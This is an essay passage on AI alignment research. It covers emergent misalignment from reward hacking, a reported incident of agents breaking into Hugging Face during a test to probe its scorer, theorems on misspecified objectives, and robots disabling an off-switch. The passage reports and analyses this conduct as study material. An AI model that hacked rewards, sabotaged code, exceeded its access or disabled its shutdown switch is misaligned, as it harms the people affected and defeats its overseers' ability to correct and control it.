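A later Anthropic experiment, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and in other tests it also began to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users, though training hadn't rewarded either behaviour. A simple desire for reward doesn't easily explain these results, which suggest that training can change a model's behaviour well beyond the actions it reinforces.

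In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

A model's written reasoning may not settle what its goals are. If it writes "to get higher reward, I should do this", "reward" may be a loose word for doing well, or the model may be repeating a familiar idea about AIs. Reward may also be a means to another goal, or a goal in itself. Turner has proposed a stricter test. He would accept that a model had become a reward optimizer if ordinary training led it to choose reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, in varied situations where the choice was clear, and if it also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

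### How many bits a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyzes mathematically what happens if a very capable AI maximizes a slightly wrong objective, leaving aside how the AI got that objective. It considers objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. In the paper's model, a designer gives the agent a reward function *r̂* that imperfectly represents the designer's real preferences, *r\**. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy that maximizes *r̂*.

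They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with a random, untrained policy will probably fall over and do little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function might rearrange the world into something nobody recognizes. Catastrophe therefore comes from competence, and they call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold *V†* somewhere between these two cases. Their main theorem gives the least information that *r̂* must contain about *r\** to avoid this:

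$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\,D_{KL}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(q)\big)$$

- *I* is the information, in bits, that *r̂* carries about *r\**.
- *q* is roughly the value of the outcome when an agent maximizes a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes (the average plus half the standard deviation).
- *D_KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities *V†* and *q*.
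- *p* measures how attainable outcomes are. For each exact outcome, take the best chance that a capable agent has of producing it, averaged over the environments it might face. The highest such average is *p*.

If *V†* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the reward function must then contain at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The factor 1/*p* appears because the designer can't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the reward function has to work like a long list of safe outcomes rather than specify just one.

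Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be far larger than half a megabyte. In their example, a coding agent runs software for a company, and an outcome is the complete record of the agent's future prompts, data and logs. Each record might take terabytes to specify, and the list might need millions or billions of such records. For the theorem to require even one terabyte per item, with *V†* at 0.5, *q* would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. It could conceivably be that small if almost every possible record is meaningless noise, but the theorem takes *q* as given and doesn't establish its size.

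The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others. An agent that learned that coffee on the left of the desk is good would then learn nothing about coffee on the right. Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups whose members all have the same value. In this version, *p* is the chance of reaching the most attainable group. If a capable robot can almost always reach the group "coffee somewhere on the desk and nothing else disturbed", *p* is close to 1 and the bound drops to about 4 bits.

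They argue that grouping is unlikely to help much, but their calculation assumes that outcomes in the same group are all attainable in exactly the same environments. This may fail for the two positions of the cup, since a pile of papers may block the left side of the desk one day and the right side another, yet the robot can put the cup somewhere on both days. The theorem is therefore a good argument against specifying a safe objective one outcome at a time, but a much weaker one against a system that has learned broad categories as people understand them.

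Marklund and colleagues also show that if a less capable agent stays close enough to a harmless random policy, some reward function with very few bits of information can make it do better than that policy. Developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early. Updating the objective as the agent works might also help, because the theorem applies only to objectives fixed in advance.

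They say their results apply to any objective that modern industrial methods produce. But a deployed model usually has fixed settings and, as they acknowledge, isn't explicitly optimizing such an objective. They leave it to future work to determine whether the model behaves as if it were.

Designers can also get the objective wrong by confusing means with ends. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that human feedback often reflects both a person's goal and their beliefs about how to achieve it. If someone rewards a coffee-making robot for filling its water tank because coffee requires water, the robot may learn to value a full tank and refuse to make coffee because that would use the water.

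### One wrong value at a railway junction

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* how good a safety test must be to exclude every catastrophic objective. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach, and values range from 0 to 1.

| Result | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
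| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four results. One of the optimizers that Cross and colleagues describe gives each result *x* a probability proportional to *p*(*x*)·e^(*k*·*g*(*x*)), where *p*(*x*) is the starting probability of *x*, *g*(*x*) is its value to the agent and *k* is the agent's optimizing power. If all four results start out equally likely, the expected human value is 0.5 when *k* is 0, about 0.26 when *k* is 10 and almost zero when *k* is 100.

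They prove that in any finite world where people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, one wrong value is enough to allow a catastrophe. Even if there are a million states, a test that lets the agent disagree with people about one of them can't exclude every catastrophic objective. If some states are perfect, the agent has to be wrong about all of them and one more, because otherwise a perfect state would tie for the top of its ranking. In their model of a continuous world, no test of this kind is strict enough to exclude every catastrophic objective.

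These results concern what could pass the test, and don't show that training is likely to put the agent's one error on the crash. If the error were instead to value "only train 1 turns" at 0.5 rather than 0.4, the agent would still send both trains straight. Cross and colleagues also assume that the agent optimizes its values as far as it can, and recommend designs that limit this, such as Taylor's quantilizers.

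### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for danger in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe intelligence as prediction, which is working out what one will observe before it happens, and steering, which is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Steering resembles the process Yudkowsky described in 2008, which pushes the future into a small target. But the new definition doesn't mention reward or require anyone to measure bits.

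They don't expect an AI to want what its training rewarded, either. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food. People ended up liking sweetness, and then invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. Similarly, an AI might learn tastes that matched its training only while its options were limited. This is close to Hubinger's argument, and it makes a network's failure to adopt reward as its goal part of the case that AI is dangerous.

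Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who were answering critics of their own work on AI, complain that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. The sweetener example shows that a selection process can produce a preference for something other than what it selected for, but not how far a trained AI's preferences will differ from its developers' wishes, or how harmful the difference will be. That depends on the training, which people can monitor and change in ways that have no counterpart in natural selection.

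### Which arguments need a maximizer

If trained networks don't value reward, the arguments about AIXI and its camera are much weaker as predictions. An agent that values good coffee has no use for a sheet of paper with a 1 on it. Ring and Orseau's argument also covers agents with other goals, but only if those goals depend on what the agent observes. The theorems by Turner and colleagues, Marklund and colleagues, and Cross and colleagues don't depend on tampering, but they assume that the agent maximizes its objective perfectly or nearly so. Bostrom's AI that keeps checking its 32 paperclips must also be a maximizer, because an agent satisfied with 99 per cent certainty would stop checking.

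Legg's warning that power amplifies intention requires only a capable machine with a harmful aim, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only an AI that steers effectively towards something people don't want. Omohundro derived his drives from expected utility, but a weaker kind of goal pursuit can produce the same behaviour. Each office robot expected to do 15 units of work if it left its switch alone and 18 if it disabled it. A robot that accepts any plan worth at least 16 units isn't a maximizer, but it will still disable the switch. A robot that accepts 14 units has no need to disable it.
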